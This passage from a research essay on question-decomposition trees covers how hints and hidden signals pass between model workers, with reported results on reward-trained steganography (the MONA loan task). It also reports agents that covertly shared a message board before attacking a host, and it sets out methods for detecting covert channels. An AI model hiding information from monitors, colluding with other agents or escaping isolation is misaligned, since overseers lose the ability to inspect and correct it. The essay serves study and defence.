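The parent gave the supporting answers too much weight. Suppose she starts out 60% sure. If she thinks each supporting answer is three times as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, three of them bring her to about 98%. But a worker who looks for a sign of indifference will usually find one whether or not she is right. If support comes back 90% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong, three supporting answers should bring her only to 68%, even if the three workers' errors are independent. The answers from the tree mostly reflect the opinion she started with, but she now holds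 it with much more confidence.

Very little information leaked here. Picking out one of four choices takes two bits, and the order of three sub-questions can carry more than that, so no practical cap on characters would have stopped the leak. The number of bits is a poor guide to the damage, because two bits about the parent's favourite answer can ruin a tree's results, while thirty bits of random variation in phrasing have no effect.

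If the parent's hunch is right, the leak is harder to notice, because the tree gives the correct answer and gets credit for reasoning the parent had already done. Ought's depth-0 test, which asked people to judge a bare claim, would not detect this, because the hunch is passed on through the sub-questions.

### Separate contexts, if the hunch stays out

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured how well isolation protects a model's answers from a hint. The experiments used an early Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections. In "chain of thought", the model reasoned step by step in one text. In "chain-of-thought decomposition", it wrote sub-questions and answered them, still in one text. In "factored decomposition", it wrote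 sub-questions, answered each in a fresh context that did not contain the original question, and then used the collected answers to choose an option.

The researchers then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer and said they were curious what the model thought. The last column below is the original accuracy minus the drop.

| Method | Accuracy without hint (%) | Drop with wrong hint (points) | Accuracy with wrong hint (%) |
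|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, after worked examples | 79.7 | 16.6 | 63.1 |
| Chain of thought | 86.0 | 21.3 | 64.7 |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6 | 29.1 | 56.5 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8 | 9.2 | 72.6 |

Splitting the question did not help by itself. With everything in one context, the model's score fell further when it wrote sub-questions than when it reasoned aloud. Separate contexts cut the drop from 29.1 points to 9.2, but lowered the score by about four points when there was no hint. The model never mentioned the hint in the reasoning that the researchers looked at, so a reader would not have known why the answer was wrong.

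The bias behind the remaining drop of 9.2 points could have entered when the model wrote the sub-questions or when it chose the final answer, because it saw the original question at both steps. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected isolation to reduce bias only "so long as the subquestions do not contain the biasing features". Their tasks made it fairly easy to keep those features out. To find out whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, the model asked when each band formed, and neither question reveals which answer the user preferred. It is harder to ask about Clara's feelings so neutrally. The prompt also included worked examples of good sub-questions, and the model often followed them by examining every answer choice in turn. A parent without such examples might write more leading sub-questions.

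Isolation also makes the final answer depend more on each worker. When the researchers planted a mistake in one reasoning step, the final answer changed 33.6% of the time under factored decomposition and 9.6% under chain of thought. This makes the written steps more useful to inspect, but it also means that a worker misled by a leading question does more harm.

### Do AI parents keep their assumptions to themselves?

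Recent systems often have a main model that splits up a job and writes instructions for other models. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, these instructions are a sub-agent's only source of context. The main model decides which hypothesis to pursue, and sub-agents gather evidence and test specific hypotheses. A sub-agent has to be told the hypothesis it is testing, which may make its search one-sided. The main model can't watch how the sub-agent reaches its conclusion, so it may miss this bias.

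*Lost in Delegation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that parents add their own beliefs. It examines search systems in which one model passes a user's request to another that does the searching, and counts details that were not in the request. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it added the medium of the item in up to 98% of queries about books from before its training cutoff. It also added the medium for books from after the cutoff, where it had much less to go on, and only 4–6% of those additions were correct. In one case, the searching model guessed the answer, 1913, and the delegating model gave that guess as its final answer. A single model can also add details when it rewrites its own search query, but a separate worker cannot tell added details from what the user asked for.

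Parents also pass on information their workers don't need. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests whether a main model can write instructions that give each sub-agent only what its role requires. The researchers planted tips on prompt writing that were useful only to the main model, and models often copied these into the sub-agents' instructions. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 2.3%, and several other leading models had much higher rates. Copying can also defeat the purpose of separate roles. For instance, a programmer given the reviewer's private tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem.

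### How far do answers follow a hint?

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, asked 14 models 42,000 factual questions, with and without an opinion from the user, to measure sycophancy, which here means changing a factual answer in response to that opinion. Every model was less accurate when the opinion was wrong. Accuracy fell most, from 0.57 to 0.28, when the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" An opinion from an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, lowering accuracy by 0.16. Opinions from another AI had less influence. So in a team of AI workers, it may matter whether a parent writes "we think" or attributes the guess to another model. The 14 models all had public weights, and some were very small. Wrong opinions affected the larger ones less, so these figures may overstate the effect on the strongest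 current systems.

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models, including recent ones from the main laboratories, yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat. Many newer models were less likely to agree with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with "Is Luna the better choice?" This apparent resistance to leading questions did not extend to other ways of expressing the same preference. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. For GPT-5.6-Luna, agreement fell 28 points with "right?" and rose 48 with the stated decision.

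Even neutral wordings gave very different results. Models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, or 31% if the user had first named both options, and yes to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. These questions don't mean quite the same thing, since either name could be good enough, but a parent might easily use one in place of another. Parikh's questions had no correct answers, so his results can show how readily answers change but not how often they become wrong.

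Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found more sycophancy in response to statements than to questions in *Ask Don't Tell*. This should favour question trees, where a parent has to ask something. But a question can contain a statement, as the question about Clara not caring did.

A hint's effect also depends on its form and on the task. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Depending on the model, between 20.2% and 44.6% of runs switched to that answer, averaged over all types of hint. By Young's counts, saying that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer worked in about 34% of runs. Moving the wrong answer to the top of the list worked in only 3%, and some of those switches may have been chance. So arrangement can carry several bits to a receiver who knows the code, but it has little accidental effect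 on one who doesn't. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) reports that hints swayed three small models more on common-sense questions than on algebra problems. Questions about a character's feelings are closer to common sense, so reading comprehension may be particularly vulnerable.

A parent who receives only the final answer may not be able to tell that a hint influenced it, and would then take it for an independent opinion. In a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time in their private reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it 93% of the time in its reasoning and never in its answers.

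The influence can also travel through text that never mentions the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes an experiment in which one model saw a hint but did not mention it in its reasoning, and sentences from that reasoning were given to a model that had not seen the hint. The second model became more likely to give the hinted answer. The effect usually built up gradually over the text rather than coming from any one sentence. Hinted models also wrote "Wait", a common sign that a model is about to reconsider, 30% less often. If the notes in a question tree behave the same way, a worker can pass on a parent's hunch without repeating it, and an inspector who reads the notes line by line may find no sentence to object to.

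## Do AI models pass hidden signals between the parts of a task?

A parent lets a hunch slip into her questions by accident, and the worker who follows it has learned nothing new. Training could turn such accidents into a reliable signal, because it reinforces any wording that raises the reward. Researchers have observed this in a small constructed task, but it is still a conjecture that it would happen in a large question tree.

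### How a reward can build a code

Suppose a developer trains a question tree by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to give the ones that earn higher rewards. Checking every message would take a lot of work, so the developer rewards only the final answer, and training applies that reward to every message in the tree.

Suppose one worker reads a passage and reports to a parent, which has to choose between answers A and B, each equally likely to be right. The worker can write "the narrator seems calm" or "the narrator appears calm". By chance, it writes "appears" in 55% of the cases where A is right and 45% of the cases where B is right. A parent that picks A when it reads "appears", and B otherwise, will be right 55% of the time instead of 50%. This earns slightly more reward on average, so training strengthens the parent's habit. The worker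 then earns more reward by writing "appears" more often when A is right and "seems" more often when B is right, so training strengthens that habit too. After enough rounds, the parent could infer the answer from that one word, while the sentence would still look ordinary.

These numbers are made up, and the process could stall at any point. A worker that openly wrote "the answer is A" would earn the same reward, so a code has an advantage only when a cap leaves no room for the plain statement or a rule penalises it. Designers of question trees impose such caps and rules.

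A code develops more easily when every node is a copy of the same model. The copies start with the same associations, so a phrase the sender tends to write in gloomy cases probably also makes the receiver's answer gloomier. Training then adjusts a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so sender and receiver change together.

### Why it isn't enough to approve each message

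Christiano's writing on "informed oversight" concerns the person or system that sets the reward. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an agent A that produces an output y and a smarter agent B that sets its reward, B(y). B wants A to do its best by B's own standard, U(y). This works if B(y) estimates U(y) so well that A can't gain by exploiting the difference. But B may be unable to estimate U(y) that well, even though it is smarter than A. In the calm narrator example, an overseer who reads "appears calm" sees a reasonable report. The signal is in how the worker's word choice varies over thousands of passages, so nobody can see it in one report.

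In 2022, Ought argued for supervising the process by which a system reaches an answer instead of judging only the outcome. For a question tree, that means scoring each step on its merits. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that developers often score each step but also reward it for the final outcome. Training then favours steps that look good and also raise the final score, including reports that carry a hidden signal.

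*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* conjectured that a model might hide information in its own written reasoning. The essay applies this idea to any system whose outputs return to it as inputs, including a dialogue or debate. A question tree filled in by one model fits this description, because one copy of the model writes each sub-answer and another reads it.

### A loan decision in two steps

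Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the idea on a two-step task. A model read a loan application and listed the relevant factors. The same model then saw only that list and replied "accept" or "reject". A separate copy, which the researchers did not train, checked the list for any mention of the applicant's nationality.

The researchers invented the applications so that nationality would reveal the correct decision. They labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded expenses, and otherwise "reject". Then they flipped 30% of the labels at random and made every "accept" applicant Welsh and every "reject" applicant English. A model that knew the nationality could therefore be right every time, while one that used only income and expenses would be right 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without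 nationality was 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

The monitor rated each list from 0 to 10, and each rating point lowered the model's reward by 0.1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step i gets credit for its own reward and for later ones, rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ and so on, where γ is at most 1 and later rewards count for less if it is below 1. The list therefore gets credit for the loan decision as well as for the monitor's rating.

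MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") gives each step credit only for its own reward, which can include an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. The overseer forms this opinion without seeing what happens next. In the loan task, the monitor's rating served as the overseer's opinion, so the list got no credit for the decision.

The table shows the incentives for γ = 1, assuming the model makes the best use of the information in the list. A list that mentions a nationality without making it central scores 7 on the monitor's scale.

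| What the list does | Monitor's penalty | Average decision reward | Credit to the list, ordinary training | Credit to the list, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the nationality | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Leaves it out | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Signals it without the monitor noticing | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Under ordinary training, the hidden signal receives far more reward than either alternative. Under MONA, it receives the same reward as leaving nationality out, so training creates no incentive to use the signal or to drop it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

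The results matched these incentives. The researchers ran each kind of training five times with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. Ordinary training pushed the decision score well above 0.4, which is impossible without using nationality. MONA reached roughly 0.4. The monitor detected almost nothing in either case, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1.

To check that nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers changed it in each application but kept the facts and the correct label the same. This change would lower a model's score from 1 to −1 if it relied entirely on nationality, and would not affect the score if it ignored nationality. The score fell sharply for the model given ordinary training and hardly changed for the one trained with MONA.

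### What the signal looked like

The ordinarily trained model signalled nationality through tone. One application came from a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, which left her $355. The model wrote that she had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income and that the margin needed careful consideration. When an English applicant's finances were fairly good, the model sometimes dwelt on information missing from the application, such as a credit history.

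Anyone who saw the two lists would guess which applicant the writer favoured, but they couldn't see that the judgment depended on nationality, because each list gave financial reasons for it. About half the applicants were Welsh, so the hidden content was a single bit, too little for a length limit to keep out.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested how far the signal depended on a private code. They gave the lists to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with the trained model's. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did nearly as well, so the writer was using a tone that any copy would respond to. Later, the untrained copy fell behind, eventually earning only about half as much as the trained model. It also did worse than it had earlier, which means that the lists had changed to suit the trained reader. Some of the gap could also have come from the trained model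 getting better at reading the same lists.

An accident in one experiment suggests that the monitor didn't cause the hiding. The researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still left nationality out and signalled it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think that earlier training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality, and that this shaped which strategies it tried. If they are right, removing a monitor from the reward would not be enough to stop a model from hiding information in its messages.

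As far as Farquhar and colleagues knew, this was the first time a standard reinforcement learning setup had led a language model to hide information in this way. Earlier experiments had usually suggested a code to the model or used a less standard mix of training methods. Here, the researchers created the incentive, but the model found the signal by itself. They also made the incentive unusually strong, because one forbidden fact predicted the right answer every time and only one message had to carry it. In a question tree, useful information is rarely so concentrated, and a signal might have to survive rewriting by several workers. The researchers did not test that, or demonstrate a code that could carry a whole argument past a human reader.

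### Other tasks and other rewards

Training can also reinforce a bad message that is in plain view. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a model write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. An AI judge checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA model's program sorted it. The ordinarily trained model's tests passed useful information from one step to the next, and the trick was visible to anyone who read them, but the reward didn't depend on anyone doing so.

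Scoring steps separately doesn't help if the scores depend on what happens next. The researchers returned to the loan task and kept MONA's short horizon, but based the reward for each list on the decision an untrained copy of the model made after reading it. The writer soon learned to signal nationality through tone again. The same could happen in a question tree if the developer rewards each sub-answer for improving the final result. Leaving the other workers untrained would not prevent this, because the worker in training can learn what they respond to.

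In another experiment, which the researchers left out of their main results, two bidders competed in a series of auctions. Each knew its own limit, the most it could sensibly pay, and each had the higher limit in half the auctions. Both would have earned more by letting the one with the higher limit win at a low price. During training, they tried several signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 if the limit was higher than usual and 0.01 if it was lower. None lasted, and the bidders settled into bidding up to their limits.

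Farquhar and colleagues think the complicated training setup most likely caused the failure, so the result is weak evidence about whether separate agents can develop a code. The bidders were also rivals, whereas workers in a tree that earns one reward for its final answer all gain when a signal works. That shared gain should make a code easier to sustain.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

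In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a different kind of hidden transmission, which they called subliminal learning. They tell a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and punctuation, train a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. The student sometimes says "cat" far more often than it did before training. They reported that this did not work when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the trait passes through the numbers only between models with the same starting point.

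In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that takes little compute because it leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. A setting called rank controls how complex the correction can be. In their tests, mostly on two small open models, the transfer was strongest at middle ranks, though the exact rank varied by animal. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights.

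How often the student showed the trait also depended heavily on the instruction at the start of the conversation. In one experiment, the trait was a love of wolves. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Nief and colleagues then trained it with an opening line that identified it as ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same line, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with 13.0% with no opening line and 0.9% with a line that correctly identified it as Qwen.

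The title of Nief and colleagues' paper may overstate LoRA's role in larger models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether LoRA was responsible in those models too.

Subliminal learning is weak evidence about messages within a task. Training on 10,000 examples lastingly changed how the student models behaved, whereas a worker in a question tree reads a message once and its weights stay the same. The students also picked up general preferences, such as a liking for wolves, which wouldn't help a worker answer a question about a particular passage.

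The effect matters more for the long-term plan behind amplification, in which a new model would be trained on the tree's answers to imitate the tree. The workers and the new model might well share a base model, so a bias in the workers could pass to the new model through answers that never mention it. Nief and colleagues' results make this less likely if the developer trains all the weights, but none of these experiments used a question tree as the teacher.

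### A message board between isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents in parallel on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them came to share a message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI. They found that these agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

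This was a failure of isolation rather than a question tree, since each agent had its own exercise. All the agents could install software from a shared store, which its makers hadn't designed to keep users apart. Any agent could create a folder there whose name the others could read, so the agents put their messages in the folder names. This resembles the file that Lampson's program leaves for its owner. A character cap on each agent's workspace would not have prevented this communication.

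The channel was covert, but the messages that METR reproduces from the board were not disguised. One was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The two z's put it at the top of the listing, and the rest was a request for ideas about a task that seemed impossible. Many messages named their sender and recipient. The agents also posted about 6,000 files as more than a million pieces of encoded text. The text looked like gibberish, but the agents encoded it to fit large files into short names, and METR could decode about three-quarters of the files. Some agents later added cryptographic signatures, which proved who had written a message but didn't hide its contents.

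METR also worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine the 18.8 million other entries in the same part of the store and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. This makes a second open message board there unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against disguised messages, because a well-disguised message wouldn't look like communication. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose work it considered unreliable.

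METR's staff found the messages on the board hard to interpret without a lot of context, while agents often seemed to understand them at once. METR suggests that the agents may have shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of them were copies of one unreleased research model. The agents also seem to have come up with the same ideas independently. One agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used, and about five hours later another did the same, apparently without having seen the first. These observations are the only sign in the case that copies shared something like a code, and they come from messages that nobody was trying to hide.

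Training may have encouraged the behaviour, but it is unclear how much, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. OpenAI said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and one researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Many agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own exercise, so an experimenter can't assume that workers won't communicate just because they have nothing to gain from it.

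### Reasoning that is harder to read

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report of a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can tell when the model is misbehaving.

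Monitorability may drop because a model does more of its work without writing it down, so a drop doesn't show that the model is hiding messages. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI said it had seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning. It found that Astra could evade its monitors, but largely in tests that instructed the model to do so. A model that can hide its reasoning when asked may not do so in normal use. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues write in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that language models "are beginning to show steganographic capabilities", but models may not use those capabilities in normal use either.

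Some researchers worry more about reasoning that never becomes text. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its computation before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that this alarmed several safety experts, who feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily claiming that the design had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

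In a question tree, that would leave inspectors with the messages between workers and little record of how each worker arrived at its message.

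## How can an experimenter detect and measure a hidden channel?

Messages between workers are recorded, so an experimenter can copy them, change them or give them to another reader. The experimenter can also pick something the receiver is not supposed to know and measure how much a message reveals about it. This works better than reading the messages for anything odd, which won't catch a worker that signals by writing "appears" instead of "seems".

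### Counting the leaked bits

Suppose the experimenter draws one of 16 secrets at random and shows it to the worker who is about to write a message. The secret has nothing to do with the task, so the message should reveal nothing about it. The mutual information between the secret S and the message M is the average amount by which reading M reduces a perfect reasoner's uncertainty about S:

I(S;M) = H(S) − H(S|M)

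H(S) is the reader's uncertainty about the secret before reading the message, in bits, and H(S|M) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With 16 equally likely secrets, H(S) is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The mutual information then ranges from zero, when the message is unrelated to the secret, to 4 bits, when the message is always enough to identify the secret.

The experimenter knows H(S) from having drawn the secret. H(S|M) is much harder to find, because it depends on the true probability of every secret given every possible message. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, describe a standard way around this. A guesser, which can be a person or a program, reads each message and gives a probability to each of the 16 secrets. The guesser's log loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability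 of 1/16 costs 4 bits. Then:

I(S;M) ≥ H(S) − average log loss

If the average loss is 2.5 bits, at least 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 bits leaked. A guesser would have a loss of 2.5 bits if they gave the right secret a probability of about 18% each time, compared with 6% before reading.

The inequality holds because no guesser can do better on average than one that uses the true probabilities. A worse guesser has a higher loss, which makes the leak look smaller than it is. The experimenter has to score the guesser on messages it was not trained on, and on enough of them to average out chance variation. If the loss varies from message to message with a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, 400 fresh messages are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.15 bits.

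A low figure is weak evidence that little information leaked, because the guesser may not know the code. A guesser who ignores the message and gives every secret a probability of 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits, so the formula gives a lower bound of zero for the leak, whatever the message contains.

Choosing the secret at random also avoids a statistical problem. According to *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), methods that assume nothing about the data cannot establish with high confidence a leak larger than about the logarithm of the number of samples. Establishing a 27-bit leak this way would take about 2²⁷ (134 million) samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) states that the log loss has no such limit, and that the error in estimating it shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. An experimenter who chose the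 secret at random already knows H(S) and needs to estimate only the log loss, so a few hundred messages can be enough to show a large leak.

Information that occurs naturally in the task is harder to use as a secret, because the receiver is allowed to know some of it. A question about Clara's letter, for example, has to reveal that there is a letter. The experimenter therefore has to measure how much the message adds to what the receiver is allowed to know. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls this quantity conditional usable information when it counts only what a given reader can use. The experimenter can compare a guesser's loss with and without the message, but the loss without it is now also an estimate. If the guesser makes poor use of the permitted information, that loss is too high and the leak looks larger than it is.

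An experimenter can turn Clara's case into a test by picking one of the four answers at random and telling the parent that a colleague suspects it. A guesser then reads the parent's sub-questions and tries to work out which answer was picked. If the guesser's average log loss is 1.2 bits, the sub-questions reveal at least 0.8 of the secret's 2 bits. The test doesn't show whether the suspicion influenced the workers who answered the sub-questions.

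### Taking the evidence away

An experimenter can also look for leaks by changing one part of a working tree and seeing how its score changes. The simplest change is to remove the source and ask workers to answer from the question alone, as Ought did with its bare claims. This can be done at every node, since a sub-question can reveal its answer even if the top question doesn't.

Workers may score above chance even if the wording doesn't give the answer away, because they are using common sense or because the test is unbalanced. Ought found that judges who saw a step's evidence generally leaned towards believing the claim, even when it was false. If 70% of the claims in a test are true, judges with that habit will look well informed. If workers score at chance, the question alone revealed nothing to readers like them, but it might still have revealed something to a reader who knows a private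 code.

The experimenter can also keep the same question and replace the sub-answers with answers from an unrelated tree. If the parent's score doesn't fall, she isn't getting her answer from the sub-answers. She may have another channel, or the question may have been easy. If her score falls, she was using the sub-answers, as the designers intended, so the drop isn't evidence of a leak.

A finer version of this test checks for signals in the wording. The experimenter takes two reports that both say the narrator is calm, one from a case where the right answer is A and one from a case where it is B, and swaps them. Both reports make the same plain statement, so if the parent's choices follow the swapped reports, something else in the text is influencing her. That could be a code or real content that the experimenter overlooked. For example, a worker may write "appears calm" because the passage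 leaves some doubt, and a good parent should take that into account.

Shuffling the sub-answers tests whether their order carries information. If the score drops, the parent was relying on order, but the cause may not be a hidden channel. For example, if the second answer names Clara's brother and the third calls him "he", the third is unclear unless it follows the second. The experimenter can rule this out by rewriting each answer to stand alone before shuffling. If the score doesn't change after shuffling, the parent wasn't relying on order, although someone else who sees the list still could.

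### Changing the words or the reader

To test for any signal hidden in the wording, the experimenter can have every message paraphrased before the receiver reads it. If the receiver's score falls, that suggests the exact words mattered. The usual innocent explanation is that the paraphrase lost some of the message's legitimate content.

Anwar and colleagues told a model to rewrite summaries of loan applications to break up any possible hidden signal while preserving the content. A model acting as judge found that the rewriting had damaged the content of 16% of the summaries. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenditures of $18,742, and in another, "12 years" became "a decade and a half".

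They also rewrote 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden signal. The accuracy of a model deciding the loans fell from 69% to 66% overall, but from 67% to 59% on applicants who should have been rejected, because the vaguer rewrites had lost some of the bad news. An experimenter who rewrites only the suspicious messages could mistake a drop like this for evidence that rewriting had broken a code. It is safer to rewrite clean messages too and count only the extra drop in accuracy on the suspicious ones.

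If the score doesn't fall, the message may still carry a signal in its meaning, for instance in which facts the writer chose to mention. Any faithful rewriting will preserve that signal.

Anthropic has used a more elaborate version of the test to look for codes that a model learned in reinforcement learning. Researchers collect the trained model's reasoning and have another model rewrite it. They then train one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the rewritten version. If the first copy performs better, the original wording may have contained useful information. Anwar and colleagues object that either result is ambiguous. Equal scores could mean the code survived the rewriting or neither copy learned to use it, and unequal scores could mean the rewriting damaged the content.

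An experimenter can test for a shared code without altering the messages by giving them to a competent outsider, such as a model from another family or, in an experiment with people, someone new to the team. If the outsider does worse than the receiver, the reason may be a shared code, but the outsider may also be less able or unused to the format. Comparing how much each gains from the message, instead of their final scores, partly corrects for a difference in ability. With people, the experimenter can also give the newcomer a list of the team's abbreviations. If that closes the gap, the channel was dense text that anyone could learn to read.

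If the newcomer does just as well, there is probably no private code, but there may be a signal that anyone can read, such as the slanted tone that appeared early in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment.

### Changing the cap

An experimenter can also plot the tree's score against the size of the cap. The score should be at chance when the cap is zero, rise as more facts fit, and level off once they all do. If the score is already high at zero, the receiver is either getting information outside the counted text or able to answer without it. A sudden rise at a small cap might come from a code, but it might also occur because the answer is short enough to fit, such as a ten-character name.

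The test is much sharper with a random secret, because nobody can know the answer beforehand. If there are n equally likely secrets and the sender can choose among only k messages, the receiver can be right at most k/n of the time, whatever code they use. Suppose there are 16 secrets and the sender must use one of four set phrases. The receiver's best possible score is 4/16, or 25%. If receivers are reliably right 60% of the time, they must be distinguishing at least 10 signals, since 0.6 × 16 is 9.6. Something besides the four phrases must be carrying information, such as the delay before the message or the budget passed with it. The cause could also be a mistake in the setup, such as a file name that shows the receiver the secret.

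### Planting a leak on purpose

All of these tests can miss a leak. To estimate how often they do, an experimenter can teach some senders a code, mix their messages with clean ones and count how many of the planted leaks a test finds. If it finds 20 out of 20, the experimenter can be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of leaks of that kind. Other kinds may be easier or harder to find.

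A test that finds the planted leaks may be reacting to the sender's style rather than to hidden information, because teaching a sender a code can also change how it writes. To check, the experimenter can train other senders in the same way but make them choose the code words at random, regardless of the secret. Their messages have the same odd style but reveal nothing about the secret. If the test flags them too, it is reacting to the style.

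### Messages that no inspector can recognise

An inspector who only reads the messages may miss a hidden channel. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, in the 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, note that no general procedure can identify exactly which covert channels in a computer system are usable. They cite a US Department of Defense guide that recommends limiting a channel's bandwidth when closing it would cost too much, and auditing the system to catch anyone who uses it. They ask whether an auditor could detect that use.

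Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the inspector's job as a statistical test. Let C be the distribution of ordinary messages and S the distribution of messages with something hidden in them. The relative entropy between them is:

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ [C(x)/S(x)]

The sum covers every possible message x. If D is zero, the two distributions are identical and no inspector can do better than guess, even with unlimited computing power. If D is small, the inspector can do only slightly better. It follows that an inspector who never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least 2^(−D) of the hidden messages, which is 93% when D is 0.1 bits. D adds up over independent messages, so if the inspector judges 100 such messages together, D is 10 bits and the minimum share missed falls to 0.1%. A slightly imperfect code may therefore be hard to detect in one message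 but easy to detect over a long record.

Cachin assumes that the inspector reads messages but doesn't alter them, and the secure schemes require ordinary messages to follow a suitable distribution. Hopper and colleagues object that his construction works only if ordinary messages are equally likely to come in any order. In real messages, some orders are usually more likely than others, since a reply has to come after its question.

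In their original 2002 paper, *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn removed that restriction by assuming that the inspector has limited computing power. Their sender and receiver share a secret key, which defines a function that turns any message into a 0 or a 1. Without the key, the results look random. To send a 1, the sender composes ordinary next messages until the function turns one into a 1, then sends that message and discards the rest. This takes about two tries on average. The receiver applies the same function to the message and reads the 1. The inspector sees a message the sender might well have written anyway.

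The proof that this can't be detected depends on several assumptions:

- The inspector does not have the key.
- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The sender can draw as many independent ordinary messages as she needs from the same point in the conversation.
- No single next message, given the conversation so far, has a probability of one half or more.

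Hopper and colleagues warn that a person may be unable to make independent draws, and that a real inspector could exploit this. Someone who has just rejected one sentence will probably write the next with the first in mind. A language model can make independent draws more easily because it can start again from exactly the same text. The secret key is a bigger obstacle for copies of one model. They could share a key stored in their weights, but an inspector who has the weights also has the key, at least in principle. The proof shows that undetectable schemes are possible if its assumptions hold, but not that training would lead workers to one.

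In practice, people who inspect language models don't know what ordinary messages look like. Anwar and colleagues point out that to collect innocent reasoning for comparison, an inspector would already have to know which reasoning is innocent. Models' normal writing also differs so much that a comparison set from one model may not suit another.

### Information that a particular reader can use

A guesser without the key would learn nothing from the messages in Hopper and colleagues' scheme, but the intended receiver can read every bit. Mutual information doesn't capture this difference, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure that depends on the reader.

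They start with V, the set of prediction methods available to the reader. H_V(S|M) is the lowest average log loss that any method in V can achieve after reading the message, and H_V(S) is the lowest it can achieve without the message. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(M→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|M)

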